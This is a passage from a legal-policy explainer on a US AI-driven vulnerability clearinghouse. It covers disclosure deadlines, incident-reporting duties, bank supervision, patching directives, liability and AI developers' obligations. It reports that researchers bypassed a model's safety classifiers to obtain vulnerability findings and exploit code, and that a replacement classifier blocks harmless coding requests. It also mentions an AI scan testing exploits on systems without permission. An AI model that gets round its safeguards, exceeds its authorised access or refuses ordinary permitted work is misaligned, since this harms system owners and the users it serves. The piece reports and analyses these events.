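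Mayer Brown's question about customers outside the programme also remains open. A software maker that found a flaw itself can normally warn anyone, unless it has agreed otherwise. If it learned of the flaw from Gold Eagle, it may have to respect the sender's restrictions. It could still tell customers to switch off a feature or disconnect a device without explaining why. But it can't quietly limit a patch to selected customers for long, because attackers who obtain a copy can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

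### An example with conflicting deadlines

People who find flaws also set deadlines. Some allow a fixed number of days with no exceptions, according to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing*. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, the security firm RCE Security publishes a flaw after 14 days if the vendor has not responded. In the firm's experience, vendors who stay silent that long rarely reply later. If the vendor responds and gives good reasons, the firm can extend the deadline to 45 days.

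Suppose a security firm with the same policy finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to manage medical devices. Suppose also, for the table, that Gold Eagle allows 45 days from the first contact with the maker and that validating the report takes three weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | The firm reports the flaw to the maker and to Gold Eagle |
| 18 December | The maker replies, and the firm extends its deadline from 21 December to 21 January |
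| 28 December | Gold Eagle finishes validation, and an analyst first contacts the maker |
| 4 January 2027 | The maker confirms the flaw, which starts a 30-day notice period in its contract with a hospital |
| 21 January | The firm's final deadline |
| 3 February | The maker's notice to the hospital is due |
| 5 February | The maker expects to finish the patch |
| 11 February | Gold Eagle's embargo ends |

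The firm would publish on 21 January, three weeks before the clearinghouse and 15 days before the patch. If the maker had not replied in December, the firm would have published a week before the analyst made contact. The conflict between the firm and the clearinghouse depends on when Gold Eagle starts counting, because 45 days from the initial report would also end on 21 January.

The firm does not have to wait for Gold Eagle unless it has agreed to. It could include its deadline in the report so that nobody is surprised, and its policy allows a further extension. Analysts can help, as Bean's team, which supports CISA's disclosure programme, already mediates between vendors' schedules and researchers' disclosure policies. In this case, everyone could reasonably agree to publish on 5 February, when the patch is ready.

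The notice to the hospital would still be due two days earlier. The maker could ask the hospital for a short delay, or it could send a notice on 3 February, recommending restricted access to the program and promising a patch. The contract would determine whether that notice is detailed enough. If attackers started using the flaw in January, the case for waiting would be much weaker and CERT/CC's practice would favour earlier publication.

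### The July 2026 guidance on disclosure programmes

In July, CISA, the NSA and their foreign partners published guidance that favours openness, for software makers and online services that receive reports from outside researchers. The agencies recommend a public disclosure policy that explains how to report a flaw, which testing is allowed, and when the company will fix the flaw and publish it. Many organisations still give researchers no clear way to report flaws, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

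The agencies advise against blanket NDAs and against silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes. Customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know it fixes a security flaw. The agencies accept embargoes but want researchers and suppliers to adjust them together and avoid undue delay. They warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and that details are more likely to leak when an embargo has many participants.

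That last warning applies directly to Gold Eagle, which is meant to bring together many companies and agencies. The agencies that issued the warning also tell suppliers to check that an outside coordinator's policies do not prohibit coordinated disclosure, for example through an NDA. By this standard, Gold Eagle could ask participants to keep a flaw quiet for a limited time, but an open-ended duty of silence would contradict advice from CISA and the NSA, which both take part in Gold Eagle.

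The guidance includes practical steps that would help a company handle reports from the clearinghouse:

- Acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days.
- Keep vulnerability reports out of the ordinary customer-support queue, where staff may overlook or accidentally disclose them.
- Show the fix to the researcher before release, to check that it works.
- Look for similar flaws elsewhere in the product.
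- Release a fix within the promised time, even if this falls outside the normal product schedule.
- Publish advisories where customers can read them without logging in or paying.

The agencies make an exception for makers of software built for government use, who should disclose flaws privately. They also recommend "safe harbor" wording, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its policy in good faith.

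The guidance is advisory and does not bind private companies. It does not mention Gold Eagle, although Covington's lawyers discussed the two together on Inside Privacy as signs of growing government attention to coordinated vulnerability management. A company negotiating with the clearinghouse could still cite the guidance when objecting to a broad confidentiality clause.

### Why a flaw report is not an incident report

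Most reporting duties in American law arise from incidents rather than vulnerabilities. An incident is an event that actually harms or endangers a system or its data, such as a break-in. A report to Gold Eagle does not fulfil these duties, so Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* recommends reporting active incidents through the existing channels.

A vulnerability report describes a product, often without naming anyone who uses it, while an incident report describes a victim, when the attack happened and what the attacker did. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA released a new incident form on 9 November with questions about whether malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider was involved. Its questions about the attacker's activity use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. A report to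 Gold Eagle would omit most of this information.

A report to Gold Eagle also does not reach everyone who is entitled to hear of an incident. Banks, for example, must notify their federal regulator of certain serious incidents within 36 hours, and state laws require companies to tell people whose personal data has been stolen. A company that reports a flaw and later discovers that an intruder has used it must start a separate notification process, and its earlier report does not extend any deadlines.

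An AI scan can also turn a vulnerability into an incident for the system's owner. This happens if a model tests an exploit on a connected system without permission and the system fails, even if the developer only wanted to confirm the flaw.

### Reports to investors under Item 1.05

Companies listed in the United States use Form 8-K to report important events to investors. Item 1.05 of the form, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, requires a company to file within four business days of determining that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

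The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. An unexploited flaw that an AI model finds is not such an occurrence, so reporting it to Gold Eagle does not trigger Item 1.05, however serious the flaw is.

Suppose the hospital in the example belongs to a listed company. Attackers use the flaw on 12 January, and on 19 January the company determines that the incident is material. It must file by 25 January, although Gold Eagle's embargo runs until 11 February. The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects on the company. But the SEC does not require technical details about vulnerabilities if disclosing them would impede the company's response or repairs. The company can usually comply with the rule and respect the embargo by reporting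 the attack without revealing the flaw.

Attackers may learn where to look from even a careful filing, particularly if the company is known to use one main supplier. The company can delay the filing if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and informs the SEC in writing. Neither CISA nor the Treasury Department can grant that delay, so a Gold Eagle embargo does not excuse a late filing. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, so a company should check the current rule.

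### The pending rule for critical infrastructure

A second federal duty is pending. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, directs CISA to write a reporting rule for infrastructure operators. Once a covered organisation has good reason to think that a qualifying incident has happened, it will have 72 hours to report it. If it pays a ransom, it will have to tell CISA within a day. Mascellino notes that until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

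CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Many commenters wanted the rule to cover fewer organisations, impose less work and fit better with other federal reporting rules. CISA held town halls in June 2026 to hear more views, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, thought these might indicate how the agency would settle the main disputes. The final rule went to the White House on 1 October for a review that Wiley Rein, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, described as a last-minute chance to engage. The review was still pending on 10 November, and the rule does not appear to have been published by early December.

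CIRCIA will probably not make ordinary Gold Eagle reports mandatory. The statute excludes events that imminently threaten a system but have not jeopardised it, and a dormant flaw is even further from being an incident. It also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. If a water utility asks an AI developer to test its network and the test stops a pump, the utility may have nothing to report under CIRCIA. The exception would not apply without that request, which is another reason to put permission for a scan in writing.

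A company that has already told Gold Eagle about a flaw will still have to report a qualifying attack that uses it. CIRCIA allows an exception for companies that must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe, provided CISA has an agreement with that agency. A voluntary vulnerability report does not qualify for this exception. The embargo should cause little difficulty, since CISA would receive the incident report and also helps run the clearinghouse.

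### Software sold in Europe

European law creates a more direct conflict for software makers, because a flaw can itself trigger a duty to report. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the European Union, including those from American companies. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* gives December 2027 as the date for full compliance, with vulnerability reporting starting as early as September 2026, 21 months after the law took effect.

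The duty applies when a maker learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product. The maker must send European authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves. Most flaws that AI models find will not trigger this duty, because nobody has exploited them yet. But if a maker learns during a Gold Eagle embargo that attackers are exploiting one, it can't wait for the embargo to end before reporting it. Any participation agreement should therefore allow disclosures required by foreign law as well as American law.

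## How far participation is voluntary in practice

No American law requires a company to join Gold Eagle, report a flaw to it or install a patch it recommends. But a company could find it hard to stay out or ignore a warning if its regulator, its customers or a court came to regard using the clearinghouse as part of ordinary good practice.

### What the 2015 Act rules out

Under section 1507 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, nothing in the 2015 Act permits a federal body "to require a non-Federal entity to provide information" to the government or to anyone else. The Act also does not permit a federal body to withhold cyber threat indicators from a company because the company has supplied none, or to make a grant, contract or purchase conditional on supplying one. The rule on withholding matters most to a small water utility, which may have no indicators to supply.

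These provisions limit how agencies and courts may read the Act, but they do not stop an agency from demanding information under another law. Section 1507 expressly preserves duties to provide such information, so a bank examiner with a legal right to see a bank's scan results keeps that right. The provisions also apply only to federal bodies, so a state regulator, an insurer or a large customer could still ask a company to prove that it takes part.

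The rules on warnings and contracts refer only to cyber threat indicators, so they would not prevent a participation agreement from reserving early warnings for companies that lend engineers or AI models.

Under Section 1507, nothing in the Act creates "liability for choosing not to engage in the voluntary activities" that it authorises, such as monitoring systems and sharing information. Section 1505 of the U.S. Code similarly creates no duty to share an indicator, or to warn others or act after receiving one. But unlike the immunity for sharing, neither provision requires a court to dismiss a lawsuit. If an injured customer sued for negligence, the company could cite both provisions as evidence that Congress meant sharing to be optional, but the case could still go ahead.

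Companies would lose little of this protection if the Act expired on 11 December, because the provisions mainly prevent people from reading new duties into the Act itself.

### Federal bank supervision

Banks are the most likely to feel pressure to participate, because supervisors examine them regularly and can criticise a weak security programme without writing a new rule. Consumer Finance Monitor predicted in July that the federal banking agencies may eventually regard participation, or at least considering Gold Eagle's information, as "consistent with sound cybersecurity risk management practices". The agencies have long emphasised prompt patching and control of suppliers, and the clearinghouse is meant to help with both.

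For a small bank, using the information would be much easier than joining. The bank could read alerts from an industry group without signing anything, while participation might involve lending staff or promising to patch. "Consistent with" is also a mild phrase, since a supervisor can approve of a practice without criticising banks that don't follow it.

As of early December, no federal banking agency appears to have published guidance that mentions Gold Eagle. In September, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reorganised its examiners' cybersecurity work programme to match a standard federal framework but did not add or change any procedures, according to *OCC Updates Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program Structure, Keeps Procedures Unchanged* (2026). The OCC also said that the programme creates no new regulatory expectations.

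The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for examining how banks use AI in their normal business. "Super intelligence" is the agency's term for AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists credit decisions, payments and fraud detection among the uses covered, and notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The list also includes operations and risk management, so examiners might apply the framework to a bank that scans its own software with AI. The framework would then guide their assessment of the bank's AI use, but it would not require the bank to join a clearinghouse.

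Bank supervisors are already interested in how banks patch vulnerabilities. Bracken reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House hearing on 1 December that the Fed works "very closely" with the financial sector to understand how it uses AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities. The OCC had recommended timely patching in its spring risk report. An examiner could therefore ask why a bank ignored a Gold Eagle alert even if no guidance ever names the clearinghouse.

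### New York's recommendation on repair times

New York has gone further than the federal agencies. Its Department of Financial Services (DFS) licenses banks, insurers, money transmitters and other financial companies, and enforces its own cybersecurity regulation. On 21 May, before Gold Eagle existed, DFS published two letters about heightened cyber threats. It recommended that companies review their timelines for managing vulnerabilities to determine "whether accelerated detection and remediation processes are necessary" (quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*), and that they base the decision on updated risk assessments. The published summaries of the letters do not include a required number of days.

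The letters create no new legal requirements, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) points out that the regulation already requires risk assessments. Although a company can decide that its existing repair times are good enough, it would struggle to defend an assessment that ignored AI.

Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* warns that DFS often publishes non-binding guidance and later uses it as a benchmark in examinations and enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise expects targeted enforcement. Neither firm gives an example of a penalty based on such guidance, but their advice takes little effort to follow. Greenberg Traurig suggests that companies record which measures they have declined to adopt and why.

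Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask whether a company has tightened its repair timelines and how it uses public information about exploited vulnerabilities to set priorities. If Gold Eagle's alerts become widely available, DFS could easily ask how the company uses those to set priorities too.

The recommendations can also affect companies that DFS does not regulate. DFS advises financial companies to set specific obligations for their suppliers to repair vulnerabilities, so a software maker may first be affected by the New York letters through a deadline in a customer's contract.

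### What regulators may do with a report

In July, Pape reported a lawyer's warning that banks that submit flaws to Gold Eagle risk trouble with regulators as well as lawsuits. The worry about regulators is understandable because the OCC is a bureau of the Treasury Department, which leads the clearinghouse. The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, told the December hearing that the OCC draws on Treasury's cybersecurity resources.

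The 2015 Act addresses this risk. Section 1504 of the U.S. Code bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using indicators or defensive measures that the federal government received under the Act "to regulate, including an enforcement action, the lawful activities" of a company. The limit also covers activities a company carries out to meet mandatory standards. Section 1503 places a matching limit on information companies share with state and local governments.

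Suppose a bank scans its payment system and reports a flaw to CISA, which passes the report to Treasury. The OCC is not allowed to use that report to penalise the bank for the way it lawfully monitors its systems, but this protection has several gaps.

The word "lawful" creates the largest uncertainty. A regulator could argue that leaving a serious flaw unfixed for months is an unsafe banking practice, and therefore unlawful, so the limit does not apply. The bank could reply that this reading makes the limit almost useless, since regulators rarely bring enforcement actions over lawful conduct. The bank's argument is strong, but the text does not settle the matter.

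Congress also made an exception for regulators with specific authority over cybersecurity threats, who may use shared information to "inform the development or implementation of regulations" on information systems. If many banks reported similar flaws in payment software, such a regulator could use the reports to draft a rule for all of them. The scope of "implementation" is less clear. A regulator might claim that choosing which banks to inspect is part of implementing a rule, but using a report to punish the bank that sent it would conflict with the general limit. A separate exception covers the procedures that agencies create under the Act.

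The limit applies to what the government receives through the Act, but an examiner can often get the same facts another way. The OCC could ask the bank for its scan results during an ordinary examination. It could also use material in the submission that is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure, such as a note that managers had postponed the repair to save money. A bank can avoid much of the added risk from reporting by sending only the technical description.

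A report made during a lapse in the Act would not have this protection. That gives banks a better reason to pause reporting than the loss of the rules on compulsion does.

### Federal patching deadlines

CISA has set repair deadlines for federal civilian agencies, and other organisations may come to treat them as a benchmark. CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, and agencies must follow its timelines from 7 December. The deadline for a flaw depends on four questions:

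- Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give them partial or total control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the directive's deadline for every combination of answers.

| System and attack | Not in catalogue, partial control | Not in catalogue, total control | In catalogue, partial control | In catalogue, total control |
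|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not public, not automatable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not public, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Public, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Public, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

The forensic check is a search for signs that attackers have already entered the system. The directive's fixed deadlines range from three to 60 days, but an agency may leave some flaws until the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. Charfoos and colleagues described the directive's range as three to 60 days, which omits those flaws.

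The omission matters for Gold Eagle because many newly discovered flaws will not be in the catalogue. Of the eight combinations outside the catalogue, only one has a three-day deadline and two can wait for an upgrade. If a flaw in a bank's document-upload page let attackers take over the server with an automated attack, a federal agency with the same flaw would have three days. Now suppose a flaw affects a water utility's pump controller that nobody can reach from a public network, and attackers cannot automate the attack. An agency with that flaw could wait for the next major upgrade, but if CISA later added the flaw to its catalogue, the deadline would be 14 days.

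CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to adopt the directive's actions, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the agency's acting director urged all partners to adopt "similar actions". A company could do so by ranking its security flaws the way the directive does but setting different deadlines.

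In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), Wiley Rein warned that people might wrongly treat the directive as a patching schedule for every organisation, and called its timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The firm also expected deadlines to appear in federal contracts, because CISA has told agencies to check that contractors who support or operate their systems can help them comply. The 2015 Act would not prevent such deadlines, because its rule on contracts concerns supplying indicators, not patching.

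Cloud companies that serve the government face a firmer requirement. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, announced in June that new vulnerability rules aligned with the directive would become mandatory on 7 December. It had planned to require them from June 2027. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

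FedRAMP allows providers some flexibility. For example, they can make a flaw unreachable from the internet when they cannot fully repair it. But unless providers have evidence to the contrary, they must assume that attackers can automate an exploit, which shortens most of the deadlines in the directive's table. A provider that runs the same software for federal and commercial customers will probably patch both at the same speed. Private companies may therefore end up following the federal deadlines even though no one has ordered them to.

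### Why companies may miss the deadlines

Wiley Rein notes that the directive's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch yet, although Gold Eagle will often learn of a flaw before the vendor has written a patch for companies to install.

A company may also lack the information to work out its deadline. CISA publishes answers to three of the four questions for flaws with a CVE ID, but an embargoed flaw may not have a public entry. Moussouris thinks two or three of the answers depend on the organisation, while CERT/CC holds that only public exposure depends on the particular system and that the other three questions are about the vulnerability. If CERT/CC is right, a central clearinghouse could do most of the ranking, but each company would still have to check whether outsiders can reach its equipment.

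Federal agencies can contact CISA when a patch causes severe difficulty. Private companies have no equivalent, so they must justify a delay themselves.

DFS recommends shorter repair times, but also additional testing and human oversight before companies put AI-generated code into production. Because testing takes time, a bank that receives an AI-written patch for an urgent flaw may find it hard to do both. It could restrict access to the affected service while it tests the patch, though this is harder if customers need the service all day.

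Charfoos and colleagues advise organisations to consider, before taking part in Gold Eagle, whether they can meet accelerated patching timelines. This is sensible even without a contractual deadline, because each alert will make it easier for others to measure how long an organisation takes to patch.

### Knowing about a flaw and leaving it open

Regulators have previously punished a company for failing to act on a known flaw. In March 2017, the Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, a credit-reporting company, to a critical vulnerability in software it used. Equifax's security team ordered staff to patch it within 48 hours but did not check that they had, and attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission, another federal agency and the states. The 2015 Act's limits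 on using shared information were in force throughout, but they probably did not matter because the software's maintainers had already published the flaw.

Customers can also sue for negligence. They generally have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. Courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent. A Gold Eagle alert could show what the company knew and help prove that precautions were available.

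Suppose the bank with the vulnerable upload page receives an alert and a patch on 4 January. It plans to test the patch for two weeks and leaves the page running in the meantime. On 13 January, thieves use the flaw to steal loan applicants' data. The applicants' lawyer could point out that a federal agency would have had only three days to act.

The bank could answer that the directive does not apply to it, so missing the deadline is not automatically negligent. A court might still treat the deadline as evidence of what a careful organisation would do. The bank could also say that a faulty patch might have interrupted payments. That is a good reason to test the patch, but not to leave the upload page open. The bank could have closed the page on the first day, accepted documents another way, and tested the patch without exposing its customers.

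The applicants would still have to prove that the flaw caused their losses. If the thieves had entered with a stolen password, the ignored alert would support the applicants' case much less. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm.

The water utility could use the same directive in its defence. If it postponed a repair to an isolated pump controller until a scheduled upgrade, it could show that CISA allows federal agencies to do so in similar circumstances. It should keep a record showing that the controller was isolated, since the argument fails if an engineer connected it to the internet.

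A company that refuses Gold Eagle's alerts so that nobody can prove it knew of a flaw could still be held liable, as the maritime case *The T. J. Hooper* suggests. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked reliable radios, which would have received the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that an industry's common practice does not always amount to reasonable care.

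A company that stayed out of Gold Eagle would have a better defence today than the tugboat owner had, because it can get many warnings from other sources and cannot easily judge the benefits of a programme whose terms are unpublished. It can also cite the 2015 Act's provision on non-participation while the Act remains in force. That defence would weaken if most of its competitors were receiving the alerts and it had missed an alert about the flaw that attackers used.

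## Legal questions particular to AI developers and researchers

An AI developer can contribute to Gold Eagle by supplying a model for others to scan with, or by running the model itself and reporting the flaws it finds. A developer that supplies a model has to worry about what others do with a powerful hacking tool, while one that runs its own scans is responsible for its tests and the accuracy of its reports. Developers of the most capable models also negotiate with the government over when they may release them, and those talks can affect how freely they decide whether to participate in the clearinghouse.

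### What developers have agreed to do

On 30 June, two weeks before the launch, Anthropic committed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to "participate in the interagency cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse" created under section 2(d). The company did not specify whether it would supply models, findings or staff. It separately promised dedicated teams and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, but did not assign either to Gold Eagle.

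A White House official has since named Anthropic's Mythos as a model that Gold Eagle would use. The government has not published its list of participants, and no other AI developer appears to have made a similar public commitment. OpenAI has its own programme, announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, to provide $1 billion in subsidised model access, training and support to those who protect essential services.

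### Supplying a model

Models that help find flaws can also help attackers, so developers restrict them. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests and even some defensive work, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a few partners. Gold Eagle would probably need a model like Mythos 5, and anyone who stole a participant's login could then use the model for attacks. A supplier should therefore insist on named users, access logs and the right to cut off an account immediately.

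A developer's contracts also determine what users may report. Anthropic originally required its partners in Project Glasswing to keep their findings inside the programme. A bank that used Mythos to find a flaw could have broken that rule by telling Gold Eagle. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic changed the terms in May so that partners could share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure standards. A bank that uses another developer's model should check whether its contract also allows it to share findings.

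### Reporting thousands of flaws

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. That is roughly double the share Moussouris cited in the summer. But the number of unpatched flaws has grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, although Anthropic has since changed how it counts duplicates. A developer that holds records of so many unpatched flaws is an attractive target for hackers, whether or not it joins Gold Eagle.

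Anthropic's own disclosure deadlines could also conflict with Gold Eagle's. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, the company aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, unless it has a compelling security reason to wait. If Gold Eagle adopted CERT/CC's 45-day target for every flaw, Anthropic would be ready to publish details of critical and high-severity flaws 15 days before that target. Anthropic could treat a request from the clearinghouse as a security reason to wait, but it would be better for the two to agree on this before Anthropic submits thousands of reports.

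### Early government access to models

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets up a separate voluntary scheme for the AI models themselves. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they help the government choose. Because the 30 days come before release to those partners, the public could wait longer than a month for the model.

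| | Gold Eagle | Early model access |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the order | Section 2(d) | Section 3 |
| What it examines | Flaws in software | Cyber abilities of AI models |
| What a developer offers | Findings, scanning or staff | A model before release |
| Main government decision | Which flaws to fix first | Whether a model is a covered frontier model |
| Protection for the developer's information | General laws, mainly the 2015 Act | Confidentiality and intellectual-property terms in the framework |
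| Written terms in early December 2026 | None published | Finished in August but not published |

The White House finished the framework for early access by its start-of-August deadline. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials went through the final version with companies on 4 August, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would receive the details.

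Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that, under the framework, a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though the framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. Open models, which others can download and run, are excluded, and developers of less advanced systems will probably not be covered. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. The government would store submitted models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log who used them.

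The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know. It does not appear to have been published by early December.

K&L Gates advises AI developers to follow both Gold Eagle and the section 3 process, even though Gold Eagle does not change that process. Treasury, the NSA and CISA have leading roles in both. The choice of trusted partners may also determine which banks and utilities can scan their systems with a new model first. In *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a June note for the law firm Lewis Brisbois, Wiley (2026) suggested that infrastructure operators contact the agencies early to improve their chances of selection.

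The schemes could also overlap during a test. If government staff use an unreleased model and discover a flaw in a water utility's software, somebody should report it to Gold Eagle, but the report might reveal what the model can do. The published order does not address this. A developer should ask for a term that lets testers report flaws without naming the model.

The 2015 Act's confidentiality rules would not cover a model, because a model is not a cyber threat indicator. Developers would have to rely on the framework's own terms and on general trade secret protections. Wiley advises them to check who will receive the material and how the government will protect model weights, the numbers that contain what a model has learned. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

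### The June shutdown

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

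The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specific reasons. It later tested older and weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit. Anthropic reported these results itself, but it named the models it tested, so others could check the claim.

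Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which made the public model somewhat less useful to the defenders Gold Eagle is meant to help.

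Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis for the ban "novel and uncertain". Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, yet restricted all foreign nationals. The government can treat the release of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but a person who uses Fable 5 receives only answers, not the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers.

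A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. The courts may now decide that there is nothing left to fix and never settle the question. Developers also have limited ways to challenge such a ban, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

### What the shutdown implies about bargaining

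Under section 3(c) of the order, section 3 cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute anyway. But section 3(c) does not limit Commerce's powers under export law, and section 5 prevents developers from enforcing the order in court. Developers therefore cannot rely on the word "voluntary" in the order to protect them from other forms of pressure.

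Other developers appear to have noticed. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the export ban as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The think tank strongly criticizes the administration, but lawyers with no such position had similar concerns. Wiley had warned that participation might prove "closer to de facto mandatory", and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form".

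It is less certain that the ban pushed Anthropic into Gold Eagle. The company announced its participation on the day the government lifted the controls, which makes the commitment look like part of a settlement. Fortune (2026) also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. But Anthropic had been working with Treasury and other agencies for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order, so it may have planned to join anyway. No published document shows that the government demanded that Anthropic join.

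The government also needed Anthropic's Mythos model. Commerce restored defenders' access to Mythos 5 before it allowed public access to Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Two weeks after the controls ended, a White House official presented Mythos as one of Gold Eagle's tools. A developer whose model the clearinghouse wants can use that interest to negotiate, preferably before promising to take part.

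An AI developer should ask for advance notice of any restriction, written reasons and a named official who can resolve the matter quickly. It should also ask what would happen to Gold Eagle scans during another ban, since a repeat of the June order could force foreign engineers to stop checking findings halfway through a project. The government is unlikely to promise never to restrict a participant's model, but it could agree to a procedure for keeping urgent security work going.

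### Scanning a copy and scanning a live system

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Among other things, it prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It also covers people who have permission to use part of a computer but enter another part that is off limits. Good intentions are not a defence, so a researcher who breaks into a bank's server to warn the bank may still commit a crime.

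Someone who downloads an open-source program and attacks the copy on their own computer faces little legal difficulty. They need no one else's permission to access the machine, and open-source licences generally allow people to run and study the code. Anthropic used this approach for a flaw in the Firefox browser, which a researcher confirmed on a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from other systems) before the company reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla. Testing a copy of proprietary software is riskier, because the licence may forbid it and the maker could sue for breach of contract.

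If the same researcher tried the exploit on a bank's website, they would need the bank's permission. Loading a public page to see which software version a server runs is unlikely to count as hacking, since it is close to what any visitor does, but using a flaw in that version to get past a login page probably would count. Courts have not said precisely when automated scans count as hacking if they send thousands of unusual requests but don't enter a restricted area.

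Gold Eagle does not change who can give permission to scan a network. If a Treasury official asks a developer to scan a water utility's network, the developer still needs consent from the utility, and possibly from a cloud provider that hosts part of the network. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised protective work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A developer working for the NSA might try to rely on this exemption, but that would be a considerable risk, and the developer could ask the utility for consent instead.

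### The policy on good-faith research

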